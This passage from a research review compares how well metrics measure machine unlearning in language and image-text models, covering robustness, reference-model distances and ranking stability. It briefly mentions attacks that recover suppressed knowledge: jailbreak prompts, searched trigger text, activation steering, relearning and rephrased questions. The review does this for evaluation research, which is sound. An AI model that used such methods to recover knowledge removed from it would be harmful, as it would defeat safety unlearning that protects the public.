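| ROUGE | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Min-K% (membership) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| LOSS (membership) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
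| Min-K%++ (membership) | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength ranks first overall, as it did for Wang and colleagues. The Truth Ratio is the most faithful metric but ranks third because many unlearned models regain a high Truth Ratio faster than the reference does. The four membership tests are the least robust, although one of them, Zlib, is faithful enough to rank above two versions of ROUGE. The metrics' robustness and faithfulness rankings are almost unrelated (Kendall's tau-b of −0.23, calculated from the printed scores).

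Some of the differences under quantization arise because $Q$ is a ratio. An answer probability that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 gets 0.5, the same as one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4. ROUGE rarely gets that close to zero, since even wrong answers share words with the right one, and a rise from 0.30 to 0.31 gets 0.97. The Truth Ratio is about 0.5 for a model with no preference between true and false answers, so a small rise from there also has little effect on $Q$.

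Extraction strength has a different advantage, because it can stay the same when knowledge returns. Suppose a model gets tokens 2, 5, 7 and 10 of a ten-token answer wrong before quantization and only token 10 wrong afterwards. Exact memorization rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so $Q$ is 0.67. Extraction strength stays at 0, since the last token is still wrong. It looks more robust only because it is less sensitive. Its high AUC doesn't show that it would detect a partial recovery like this one.

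Dorna and colleagues combine robustness with faithfulness because a metric that always gave the same score would be perfectly robust but useless. The probability of a paraphrased answer comes close to having this problem. It has the best relearning score, at 0.98, and the worst faithfulness of the 12 metrics.

### Different winners on image-and-text models

*Open-MMUnlearning* applies the same two interventions and the same filters to LLaVA-1.5-7B, with these results:

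| Metric | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.950 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.978 | 0.921 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.896 |
| KS-Test | 0.900 | 0.727 | 0.804 | 0.888 |
| Answer probability | 0.928 | 0.789 | 0.853 | 0.887 |
| GradNorm (membership) | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.873 |
| LOSS (membership) | 0.988 | 0.703 | 0.821 | 0.817 |
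| Zlib (membership) | 0.985 | 0.623 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.689 | 0.793 |
| Cloze accuracy | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.766 |
| Min-K% (membership) | 0.959 | 0.555 | 0.703 | 0.755 |
| Classification accuracy | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.740 |
| Min-K%++ (membership) | 0.753 | 0.297 | 0.426 | 0.493 |

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, BLEU and ROUGE-L rank highest overall, and the Truth Ratio has the highest robustness. Dorna and colleagues ranked ROUGE much lower, at eighth of 12. But the two studies could not have had the same top metric, because *Open-MMUnlearning* didn't test extraction strength or exact memorization, and Dorna and colleagues didn't test BLEU.

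On the seven metrics the two studies share, the overall rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.52 and the robustness rankings a tau-b of 0.59 (both calculated from the printed scores). Agreement is much better than for faithfulness, where the figure was −0.29. The agreement on robustness comes entirely from both studies ranking the four shared membership tests below the other three metrics. Of the nine pairs within those two groups, four are in the same order, four are in opposite orders and one is tied. GradNorm, a membership test that only *Open-MMUnlearning* evaluated, is an exception to the low ranking, with a robustness of 0.943.

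ROUGE's robustness differs greatly between the studies, at 0.64 and 0.978. One reason is that *Open-MMUnlearning* calculates its quantization ratio from a forgetting score, where higher means more forgotten, while Dorna and colleagues use a knowledge score. If the knowledge score rises from 0.02 to 0.10, Dorna and colleagues' ratio is $0.02/0.10 = 0.2$. The same change lowers the forgetting score from 0.98 to 0.90, so *Open-MMUnlearning*'s ratio is $0.90/0.98 \approx 0.92$.

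The benchmark makes high scores even easier to get because models with and without the training data score so similarly. On the forget set, the original model had a ROUGE-L of 0.242 and the reference had 0.207. If quantization took a model all the way from the reference's level back to the original's, the ratio of forgetting scores (one minus ROUGE-L) would still be $0.758/0.793 \approx 0.96$, so a metric can hardly fail this test.

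The relearning ratio doesn't have this problem, because it compares changes, and their size doesn't depend on the direction of the scale. ROUGE-L still scores 0.964 on this ratio, compared with 0.48 in Dorna and colleagues' study. This may be because full training on the forget set barely changed ROUGE-L or cloze accuracy on this benchmark, so a short relearning run is unlikely to reveal a difference.

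BLEU leads only when these robustness scores are counted, and it ranks fourth on faithfulness alone. Extraction strength also ranks first on text models only when robustness is counted, but the case for it is somewhat stronger because Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different test. However, both studies used TOFU, and nobody has yet run extraction strength through the image-and-text version.

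### Predicting attacks from internal activations

Running attacks takes a lot of compute, so a metric that could predict their success from an unattacked model would be useful. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for one in the model's internal activations. For example, they take questions about Harry Potter and make a copy of each, replacing the real names with invented ones. They run the model on both versions and subtract one set of activations from the other, which should leave mostly what is specific to Harry Potter. They expect these differences to point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the topic, and to scatter if it doesn't.

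All nine of Peleg and colleagues' measures separated Harry Potter questions from TOFU questions across ten models, but the comparison may be flawed. The Harry Potter questions repeatedly involve the same few characters, so the same names change each time. The 100 TOFU questions are a random sample from a benchmark with 200 authors, so most involve a different name. The TOFU differences might scatter for that reason alone, even in a model that had learned about every author. Comparing Star Wars with the same TOFU questions, as Peleg and colleagues also do, doesn't remove this problem.

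The unlearning experiment avoids this comparison. Peleg and colleagues applied five methods to three models and three topics (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare). They correlated each activation measure with the success of four attacks across the 44 or 45 runs with complete data. The attacks were putting worked examples in the prompt, searching for a string of text that triggers the answer, steering the activations, and membership inference.

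| Attack | Strongest significant Spearman correlation | Stable and significant in the follow-up check? |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | −0.51 (more scatter, less recovery) | Yes |
| Searched text | −0.51 (more similar raw activations, less recovery) | No |
| Activation steering | +0.48 (more scatter, more recovery) | No |
| Membership inference | None | No |

The follow-up check used only the 26 or 27 runs with low forget-set scores and good utility, and repeated the calculation leaving out one run at a time. Only the attack with examples in the prompt gave correlations that were both stable and statistically significant.

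Even that result has limited practical value, because this attack recovered almost nothing from any of the models, so the correlation reflects very small differences in recovery between runs. The result for searched text is also weak, because that attack never succeeded on Llama-3-8B, whatever the unlearning method. Any measure that happened to distinguish that model from the other two would therefore correlate with the attack's success. Peleg and colleagues also report correlations of up to −0.89 at single layers, but these come from 11 to 15 runs and a search over many layers and measures.

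A more basic problem is that the correlation changes sign depending on the attack. Greater scatter goes with less recovery from examples in the prompt but more recovery through steering, so a developer couldn't treat high scatter as a sign of either safety or danger. Peleg and colleagues suggest that prompting works only if there is one coherent direction to revive, while the other attacks work better when there are many directions to exploit, but they say they haven't tested this explanation.

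### Is the metric at fault, or the unlearning method?

One objection to all these tests is that a score may jump after an attack because the unlearning was shallow, even if the metric worked properly. Other researchers treat such a jump as evidence about the unlearning method. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) lists resistance to attack as a property of unlearning, alongside effectiveness and utility. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), a model unlearned with NPO on MUSE's news articles lost the effect after more than 100 steps of training on part of the forget set. The paper counts this as a weakness of NPO. Dorna and colleagues would count a similar recovery against the metric that had rated the model as unlearned, if the model recovered faster than the reference.

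Both can be right, depending on what the metric is supposed to measure. When a model refuses to answer, a low ROUGE score correctly shows that the knowledge is suppressed, but not that it has been removed. If the score later jumps, the fault lies partly with the method, which only suppressed the knowledge, and partly with ROUGE, which doesn't distinguish suppression from removal. Wang and colleagues accept that the two kinds of fault are hard to separate, and try to average out the influence of methods by including several methods, models and forget sets.

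The average still depends on which methods are in the pool. If every method erased the knowledge completely, even a poor metric would look robust, because no attack could bring the knowledge back. Extraction strength's score of 0.79 therefore reflects those 400 models as well as the metric, and it could change as methods improve.

Comparisons between metrics are more informative. If two metrics score the same model before and after the same attack and only one score jumps, the method can't fully explain the jump. Dorna and colleagues' second filter weakens this comparison because it keeps different models for different metrics. They could strengthen it by also reporting results for the models that pass every metric's threshold.

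A metric whose score jumps after an attack may have missed knowledge that was already there, or it may be the only metric sensitive enough to detect knowledge the attack restored. The jump therefore doesn't show that the metric is worse, even when metrics are compared on identical models. Distinguishing the two explanations requires models whose knowledge is known for certain before and after the attack, such as models with a removable refusal adapter. Removing the adapter leaves the stored facts unchanged, as Wang and colleagues' argument requires, so a metric that rose sharply would have been measuring the refusal.

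## Comparing metrics with a model retrained without the data

Researchers can also test metrics without attacks, by using the retrained model as a reference. If successful unlearning means resembling that model, a good forgetting metric should rank unlearned models by how close they come to it. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) tried this on 234 models in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, the current version of a preprint first titled *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning*.

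Khan and colleagues tested unlearning on models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The base models are LLaVA, BakLLaVA and a Qwen-based model, all from the LLaVA family. The questions come from MMBench, a general test of image understanding, and ScienceQA, a set of science questions. Each forget set holds 100 questions. They ran six unlearning methods at three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001). They used three random seeds for LLaVA and BakLLaVA on both benchmarks, which produced 216 models. They used one seed for the Qwen-based model on MMBench, which added 18.

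### A distance made of two accuracies

Forget accuracy (FA) is the share of forget-set questions that a model answers correctly, and retain accuracy (RA) is the same for the retain set. With stars for the reference's scores, the distance from the reference is

$$D = |\text{FA} - \text{FA}^*| + |\text{RA} - \text{RA}^*|,$$

up to a constant factor that doesn't affect rankings. If the reference scores 0.80 and 0.90, an unlearned model with 0.85 and 0.84 has a distance of $0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11$.

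$D$ is calculated from forget and retain accuracy, so its correlations with those two metrics follow partly from its definition. The other three metrics in the audit don't have this problem. Activation distance measures how far a model's activations on the forget questions are from the reference model's. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two models' predicted probabilities on the same questions. The third metric is a membership inference attack based on the model's confidence.

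$D$ is also a loose standard. Two models that each answer 80 of the 100 forget questions correctly have the same forget accuracy, but if they get entirely different questions wrong, they differ on 40 questions.

### When lower forget accuracy stops being better

The model retrained without the forget set still answers between 77% and 85% of the forget questions correctly. Khan and colleagues explain that some answers can be inferred from the retained data. The base models could presumably also answer many of the questions before any finetuning. The original model, which trained on the forget set, scores only 18 to 21 points higher than the retrained model in the main settings. To match the retrained model, an unlearning method therefore has to lower forget accuracy by only about 20 points.

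Whether methods stop forgetting in time depends on update strength. Khan and colleagues ranked the six methods on MMBench with LLaVA, once by forget accuracy and once by $D$, with the smallest value first each time. At the smallest learning rate, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods were in the same order in both rankings (Kendall's tau = +0.87). At the largest, all 15 pairs were reversed (tau = −1.00).

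An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference has a forget accuracy of 0.80 and a retain accuracy of 0.90.

| Method | Weak update: FA | RA | D | Strong update: FA | RA | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Method C has the lowest forget accuracy under both weak and strong updates. It is the closest to the retrained model when updates are weak, because all three methods are still above that model's forget accuracy. With strong updates, all three fall below it and also lose retain accuracy, so C is the farthest away.

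Six methods have 720 possible orders, so a perfect reversal is unlikely to be chance. A much better explanation is that any drop in forget accuracy below the reference's level adds to $D$ by definition. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about the models' internal knowledge. It still matters for reading leaderboards, because a paper that used a high learning rate and ranked methods by lowest forget accuracy could put them in exactly the wrong order for data deletion. A developer removing hazardous knowledge might accept the overshoot, but not the accompanying loss of retain accuracy.

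### Pooling working and broken models

Khan and colleagues call a model healthy if its retain accuracy is at least 0.70. By that standard, 170 of the 234 models are healthy. Nearly all of the 64 unhealthy models were unlearned at one of the two larger learning rates. The exceptions are Qwen models unlearned with random labels (training on wrong answers) or SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

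The correlation between forget accuracy and $D$ has opposite signs in the two groups. A positive correlation means models with lower forget accuracy are closer to the reference.

| Models | Spearman's rho between forget accuracy and D |
|---|---|
| Working | +0.47 (95% interval +0.17 to +0.69) |
| Broken | −0.88 to −0.99, depending on the setting |
| Both, BakLLaVA on MMBench | −0.50 |
| Both, Qwen on MMBench | −0.83 |

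Among models that someone might use, low forget accuracy is a moderately good sign, but the broken models make it look like a bad sign across the whole pool. Broken models can also make unrelated metrics appear to agree.

The result for working models is less certain than the one for broken models. It stays positive for retain accuracy cutoffs from 0.60 to 0.80, but ranges from +0.37 to +0.77. When Khan and colleagues analyzed each setting separately, the interval excluded zero only for Qwen and for BakLLaVA on ScienceQA. A stricter filter, which keeps only models whose retain accuracy is no more than 0.10 below the reference's, gives +0.89. They discount that figure because the filter removes most of the retain term from $D$, so forget accuracy is compared mostly with itself.

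### Matching the scores without matching the model

Every unlearned model starts as the original model, which is some distance from the reference. Khan and colleagues therefore check whether unlearning brought each working model closer to the reference than the original is.

By $D$, 132 of the 170 working models (78%) ended closer to the reference's scores than the original model was. By activation distance, only 11 ended closer, none by more than 2.2%, and the other 159 (94%) ended farther away. The median model was 13% to 31% farther, depending on the setting. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, 65 models ended closer, most of them on ScienceQA.

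This is good evidence that the methods reach the right scores without becoming the right model. It doesn't show that they moved in the opposite direction from the reference, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any change adds distance. If the original model is at distance $d$ from the reference and unlearning moves it by $e$ at a right angle to the line between them, the new distance is

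$$\sqrt{d^2 + e^2}.$$

A sideways move of $0.5d$ leaves the model 12% farther from the reference, and one of $0.85d$ leaves it 31% farther. Moves of about these sizes would produce the medians in the audit. A method could cover half the distance to the reference and still end up farther away than it started if it also changed enough unrelated activations.

Among working models, those with lower forget accuracy tend to be farther from the reference model in activations (rho of −0.57) and in predictions (−0.66). Stronger updates could cause both the lower accuracy and the greater distance. When Khan and colleagues compared only models unlearned at the same learning rate, the pattern held at the middle rate but wasn't significant at the other two.

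The pattern was similar on test questions that no model had trained on or unlearned. Models with lower forget accuracy gave the same answer as the reference less often. The correlation between forget accuracy and this agreement was 0.91 to 0.95 across all models and 0.68 to 0.89 among working ones. This check uses neither the forget set nor $D$, so overlap between the measures can't explain the correlation, though update strength still could.

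Membership inference did not track $D$. Among working models, the correlation was −0.23, with an interval that just included zero. Dorna and colleagues found that membership tests were among the most faithful metrics on text models, but every model in this audit trained on the forget set before unlearning, and a test that detects whether a model has seen data does not necessarily measure how well unlearning removed the data's influence. Khan and colleagues also used only one attack, and note that attacks calibrated to each example might behave differently.

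### Three checks before trusting any score

A forget accuracy of 20% is not evidence of unlearning if the original model also scored 20%. Khan and colleagues therefore require an experiment to pass three checks before they interpret its results.

1. **Did the model memorize the data?** The original model has to beat the reference on the forget set by a clear margin. Otherwise there is nothing to unlearn.
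2. **Does the scorer work?** The evaluator gives it answers known to be right, answers known to be wrong, and placebo answers, and checks that the scores differ as they should.
3. **Does the code do what it should?** A fault in the training or evaluation code can produce a low forget score that looks like success.

MLLMU-Bench, the benchmark of invented people, narrowly failed the first check. In the second, a token-overlap score failed to detect memorization, probably because wrong answers share so many words with right ones. For the third, Khan and colleagues planted two bugs, and both removed the memorization without producing an error message.

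The first two failures add to the doubts about the metric rankings in *Open-MMUnlearning*, which used MLLMU-Bench and ranked two overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE-L, highest. The audit can't establish whether those rankings are wrong, because another team's finetuning might have worked better.

Passing the first check doesn't show what the model memorized. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) warns that testing a model on the same examples it unlearned can overstate forgetting. Khan and colleagues followed this up by rotating the answer options so that the correct answer had a different letter. The original LLaVA model's accuracy on the MMBench forget set dropped from 0.99 to 0.88, and its lead over the reference shrank from 0.18 to 0.05, because it had mostly memorized particular questions in a particular layout.

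They then trained new LLaVA models on four orders of the options and held out the fully reversed order for testing. The original model now led the reference by 0.14 even in the reversed order, so it had learned something about the content. Some of that knowledge was recoverable after unlearning. Of the ScienceQA questions that unlearned models got wrong in the usual order, they answered 25% correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%. These models came from one base model and one seed, but the ScienceQA result clearly shows that a model can have low forget accuracy and still retain some of the knowledge. The main experiment had shown no such effect, perhaps because its models had learned less of the content.

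### What the earlier version reported

The earlier version of the audit concluded more simply that the standard metrics contradict each other. According to its abstract, the metrics split into two groups across 36 unlearned models. Forget accuracy, retain accuracy and membership inference mostly agreed with one another, and activation distance mostly agreed with Jensen–Shannon divergence. Agreement between the groups was close to zero or negative, with a Kendall's tau of −0.26 for forget accuracy and activation distance. The average tau over all pairs of metrics was 0.086, compared with 0.158 for an image classifier.

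| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned models | 36 | 234 |
| Methods | 4 | 6 |
| Learning rates | 1 | 3 |
| Base models | LLaVA, with a small check on BLIP-2 | LLaVA, BakLLaVA, Qwen-based |
| Benchmarks | MLLMU-Bench, UnLOK-VQA, MMUBench | MMBench, ScienceQA |
| Distance from the reference | Difference in adapter weights | Difference in forget and retain accuracy |

The current version also adds the validity checks. MLLMU-Bench, one of the three benchmarks in the earlier version, fails the first check.

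The earlier agreement figures are weak evidence. In the results printed for one seed, all four methods had a forget accuracy of 0 on MLLMU-Bench and 1 on UnLOK-VQA, and they also tied on retain accuracy. Kendall's tau is undefined when every method ties, so any average that includes these benchmarks depends on how the calculation treats ties. On MMUBench, three methods scored 0.833 and the fourth scored 0.867, a difference of one of the 30 forget questions.

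The reported average of 0.086 also doesn't match the ten correlations printed in the paper. Their mean is 0.18, about twice as high and slightly above the figure for the image classifier. Khan and colleagues may have averaged differently, but their claim that metrics disagree more on image-and-text models depends on 0.086 being right.

A small pilot in the earlier version recovered 23 of 24 suppressed answers by rephrasing questions, asking indirectly, and proposing wrong answers for the model to reject. However, a model that knows nothing about a person might also reject a wrong birthplace, and the pilot, unlike the option-order test in the current version, did not include a comparison with the reference model.

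### Comparing whole output distributions

Accuracy compares one answer per question. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, compare everything that the two models might say. Their metric, FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), is

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log \frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log \frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right],$$

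where $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the answer distributions of the reference and the unlearned model for a prompt $c$. For language models, the evaluator samples 100 answers per question from each model, asks how likely each answer is under both, and averages the log ratios. FADE is 0 if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

They developed it because TOFU's forget quality depends on which wording of the answer it uses. Gradient ascent on the smallest forget set raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic scale, but the model still recited word for word some of the answers it was meant to forget. Its forget quality was −31.05 when scored on the original wording instead of the paraphrases. Even −5.03 fails the usual threshold, since it means a p-value of about 0.00001, so the example is a better argument against treating a rise in forget quality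 as partial success than against the metric itself.

Cho and colleagues tested five methods on TOFU, and none got close to the FADE between two models retrained with different seeds. Gradient ascent and GradDiff moved away from the reference as training went on. Inverted hinge loss (IHL) had nearly ideal forget quality and good utility on the largest forget set, but its FADE was still poor.

They found the same split in image generators that had to forget a painter's style. The usual metric, unlearning accuracy, is the share of generated images that a classifier does not recognize as the forgotten style. These are the results for Van Gogh:

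| Model | Unlearning accuracy | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 108.2 |
| Second retrained model | 0.99 | 1.9 |
| ESD | 1.00 | 209.4 |
| EDiff | 0.98 | 327.8 |
| SHS | 0.88 | 149.2 |
| SalUn | 0.26 | 216.9 |

For Van Gogh, all four unlearned models are farther from the reference than the original model is, as they are for Monet and Picasso. The two metrics give unrelated rankings (Kendall's tau is 0, calculated from the printed scores), although four methods are too few to establish much. The images help explain the distances. When asked for a Van Gogh, the retrained models consistently paint in another recognizable style, while ESD and EDiff produce pictures with hardly any style, which could reveal to an observer that Van Gogh had been removed.

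FADE tests for a match with the reference more thoroughly than $D$ does. It doesn't measure how much knowledge remains, and the difference can be large. Imagine a question with one true answer and two plausible guesses:

| Model | True answer | Each guess | Refusal | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Original | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 7.5 |
| Trained to refuse | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 27.6 |

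FADE scores the model that reveals the secret 98% of the time much better than the one that never reveals it. It penalizes refusal heavily because the reference almost never refuses, and a log ratio grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. This ranking may suit someone who has to prove that a record left no trace, but it would seem absurd to a novelist who wants a model to stop reciting a book. *TILDE* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method for image generators, avoids relying on FADE alone by also reporting separate scores for whether the forgotten concept still appears.

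### Outputs and representations in image classifiers

In Khan and colleagues' audit, pushing forget accuracy below the reference's could explain part of the gap between scores and activations. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, studied a case where this is impossible. They removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The reference never saw those classes and gets 0% of their images right, so lower forget accuracy is always closer to the reference's.

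They compared internal features using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two models represent the same similarities and differences among a set of images. A value of 100 means a perfect match. The last column below averages their results over three other image collections.

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Feature similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
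| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| Reference | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 86.9 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 86.3 |
| Finetuning on the retain set | 9.9 | 79.5 | 82.2 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1 | 73.9 | 79.2 |
| SCAR | 4.2 | 80.5 | 66.1 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| SalUn | 10.4 | 19.7 | 8.7 |
| Random labels | 6.3 | 14.3 | 5.6 |

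All nine unlearned models were more similar to the original model than to the reference. When Khan and colleagues compared unlearning with doing nothing, seven models ended farther from the reference than the original was, but pseudo-labeling and DUCK ended a little closer. (Pseudo-labeling retrains the model on each forgotten image, labeled with the original model's best guess among the retained classes, and DUCK pushes each forgotten image's features towards the nearest wrong class.) So overshooting alone can't explain the gap between outputs and internal features, and unlearning doesn't always move a model away from the reference.

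Kim and colleagues suggest that the methods take a shortcut by mainly changing the final layer, which turns features into class labels. When they applied unlearning to only that layer, they got much the same features and accuracies as when they applied it to the whole network.

The order of the methods also depends on whether one scores outputs or features, but less than they suggest. Kendall's tau-b between their combined output and feature scores, calculated from the printed results, is 0.80. Without the three broken models it is 0.60, and finetuning on the retain set accounts for all the disagreement. Metrics can therefore largely agree on which method is best but disagree on whether even that method worked.

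Membership inference again fails to identify broken models. The model unlearned by gradient ascent lost nearly all its ability to recognize retained classes, yet it scored 98% on a membership test where the reference model scored 100%.

The feature comparison leaves little room for a method to show improvement because the original model and the reference already have similar features. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the classes most similar to the test images, so that the reference could no longer learn the same features from related classes. As the number of forgotten classes rose from 100 to 300, the output scores of pseudo-labeling and DUCK stayed high while their feature scores fell.

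### Where the reference runs out

All these comparisons need a reference model retrained without the data. Kim and colleagues' reference took about 78 hours to train, compared with half an hour for the fastest unlearning methods. Nobody has such a reference for knowledge from pretraining, which WMDP and RWKU test. Khan and colleagues have one only because they finetuned their models on the forget set.

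Conclusions about unlearning finetuned knowledge may not carry over to pretrained knowledge. Chew and colleagues ran the same unlearning method on real faces and landmarks, which their models knew from pretraining, and on invented ones, which they had taught the models by finetuning. The invented knowledge collapsed within one pass over the data, while the real knowledge faded much more slowly. The learning rate at which methods overshoot could therefore be quite different for pretrained knowledge, which matters most in safety work. Chew and colleagues also point out that reverting to the model from before finetuning always removes finetuned knowledge without affecting anything else, an option that doesn't exist for pretrained knowledge.

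Even when a retrained model is available for comparison, it is only one of many that retraining could have produced. Cho and colleagues asked three models, retrained with different seeds, about the profession of an invented author's father. The first model's most probable answer was "a professional videographer", with a probability of about 0.30. The probability of that answer was about 0.06 and 0.002 in the other two. Cho and colleagues describe the three models as consistent, and they are compared with the unlearned models, none of which gave that answer a probability above one in a million. But a metric precise enough to distinguish two good unlearned models might also distinguish two retrained ones.

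Retrained models differ from one another, so FADE reports the distance between them as a baseline. Khan and colleagues' audit has only one retrained reference model per setting, trained with a single seed. Without a second, it is unclear whether ending 13% to 31% farther from the reference in activations is a large failure or about what retraining with another seed would have produced.

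## Whether rankings hold across benchmarks, base models and tuning

A developer who picks an unlearning method from a leaderboard will probably use it with a different base model, different data to remove, and different training settings. The leaderboard is useful only if the methods that did best there still do well after these changes. Few studies have tested this directly, and fewer have changed only one of these factors at a time. Most of the evidence comes from tables published for other purposes, so the Kendall's tau values below are all calculated from printed scores.

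### Another benchmark

*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same seven methods on TOFU, WMDP and both parts of MUSE, although its aim was to make tuning more efficient. The methods were GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and four newer ones. Three of the newer methods, WGA, SatImp and BS-T, add weights to the forget-set loss, and the fourth, LUNAR, steers the model towards refusing.

For TOFU, they print one score that combines forgetting and retention. For the other benchmarks they print the two separately. The ranks below combine them with the deviation score, which Yang and colleagues use to choose settings on TOFU:

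$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{\text{forget}^2 + (1-\text{retain})^2}$$

The deviation score is the distance, multiplied by 100, from an ideal model that scores 0 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set. On WMDP, BS-T has a forget accuracy of 0.266 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.526, so its deviation score is $100\sqrt{0.266^2 + 0.474^2} \approx 54$.

| Method | TOFU (Llama-3.1-8B) | WMDP (Zephyr-7B) | MUSE novels (ICLM-7B) | MUSE news (Llama-2-7B) |
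|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS-T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LUNAR | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| SimNPO | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| WGA | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3= |
| SatImp | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3= |
| NPO | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GradDiff | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Kendall's tau between the method rankings on TOFU and WMDP is 0.52. Between TOFU and the novels it is 0.62, and between TOFU and the news articles it is 0.78. Random rankings of seven methods would give a tau of at least 0.52 about 7% of the time and at least 0.62 about 3% of the time, so the agreement is probably real.

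The agreement comes entirely from the top and bottom of the table. BS-T is always first, and NPO and GradDiff are always the last two. Among the four methods in between, TOFU and WMDP order five of the six pairs differently. A developer could use the TOFU ranking to avoid GradDiff, but not to choose between LUNAR and SatImp.

The combined score also hides some disagreement about forgetting. GradDiff ties for second on WMDP's forget accuracy but comes last overall because its MMLU accuracy drops from 58.5% to 44.4%. Ranking the methods by forgetting alone gives a tau of 0.39 between WMDP and the news articles, 0.58 between WMDP and the novels, and 0.51 between the two parts of MUSE. WMDP barely separates the methods on forgetting, since all seven have forget accuracies between 26.6% and 29.0%, just above guessing.

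Each benchmark in the table uses a different base model, so either the benchmark or the base model could have caused the reordering. Yang and colleagues also ran TOFU on six base models, which gives some idea of the base model's effect. The average tau between two base models on TOFU is 0.66. The average tau between TOFU on these six models and another benchmark is 0.62 for WMDP, 0.65 for the novels and 0.76 for the news articles. Changing both the benchmark and the base model therefore reorders these methods about as much as changing the base model alone.

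In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared different benchmarks' questions on the same data. They taught models the personal details of 5,000 invented people, applied five unlearning methods to remove 1,000 of those people, and scored the results with measures modelled on TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and LUME. On each of three base models, the TOFU-style recall score had a tau of at least 0.8 with the main forgetting score of every other benchmark. Some of this agreement arises because gradient ascent and GradDiff, which nearly always produced the most forgetting, also broke the models. On Llama-3.1-8B, they reduced utility from 0.90 to 0.003 and 0.13, respectively. Still, the form of the question seems to matter less here than the disputes over metrics might suggest.

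These are only two papers, and neither set out to measure agreement between benchmarks. RWKU is in neither comparison.

### Another base model

K-Bench was built to test unlearned models as agents, which can write out their reasoning and call search tools before answering. A detail counts as leaked if it appears anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, answer or later summary. The K-Score multiplies three factors:

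$$K = (1 - \text{leakage}) \times (1 - \text{change on the retain set}) \times (1 - \text{added failures})$$

A method that leaks 10% of the details, shifts retain-set results by 20 points and makes the agent fail on a further 30% of questions scores $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.50$.

Yu and colleagues ran 20 published methods on three base models. The table gives the K-Scores of the three winners and of the only two methods that produced a working agent on every base model.

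| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0.76 | agent broke | agent broke |
| RMU | agent broke | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| LoKU | agent broke | agent broke | 0.74 |
| ELM | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| SKU | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| No unlearning | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| *Methods that broke the agent* | *16 of 20* | *11 of 20* | *5 of 20* |

A different method wins on each base model, and two of the winners broke the agent on both other models. An agent counts as broken if it fails on at least half of the questions. This makes the count for Llama slightly unfair, because the Llama agent already failed on 50.5% before any unlearning. But most methods did real damage to it, since 14 of the 16 raised its failure rate by at least 10 percentage points.

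A second experiment by the same team suggests that rankings are much more stable. It covers six methods, three base models and three random seeds, for 54 runs. The choice of method explains 64% of the variance in K-Scores, and the base model explains 9%. Another 24% comes from the interaction between the two, meaning that the gaps between methods change from one base model to another. Spearman's rho between the method rankings on different base models is 0.77 to 0.94.

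Here too, a different method won on every base model despite the high correlations. With six methods and no ties, a rho of 0.94 means that exactly one pair of adjacent methods swapped ranks. Since the winners differ, that pair must be the top two. Yu and colleagues conclude that only the best methods change order across models, while the division between methods that forget selectively and methods that break the agent stays the same.

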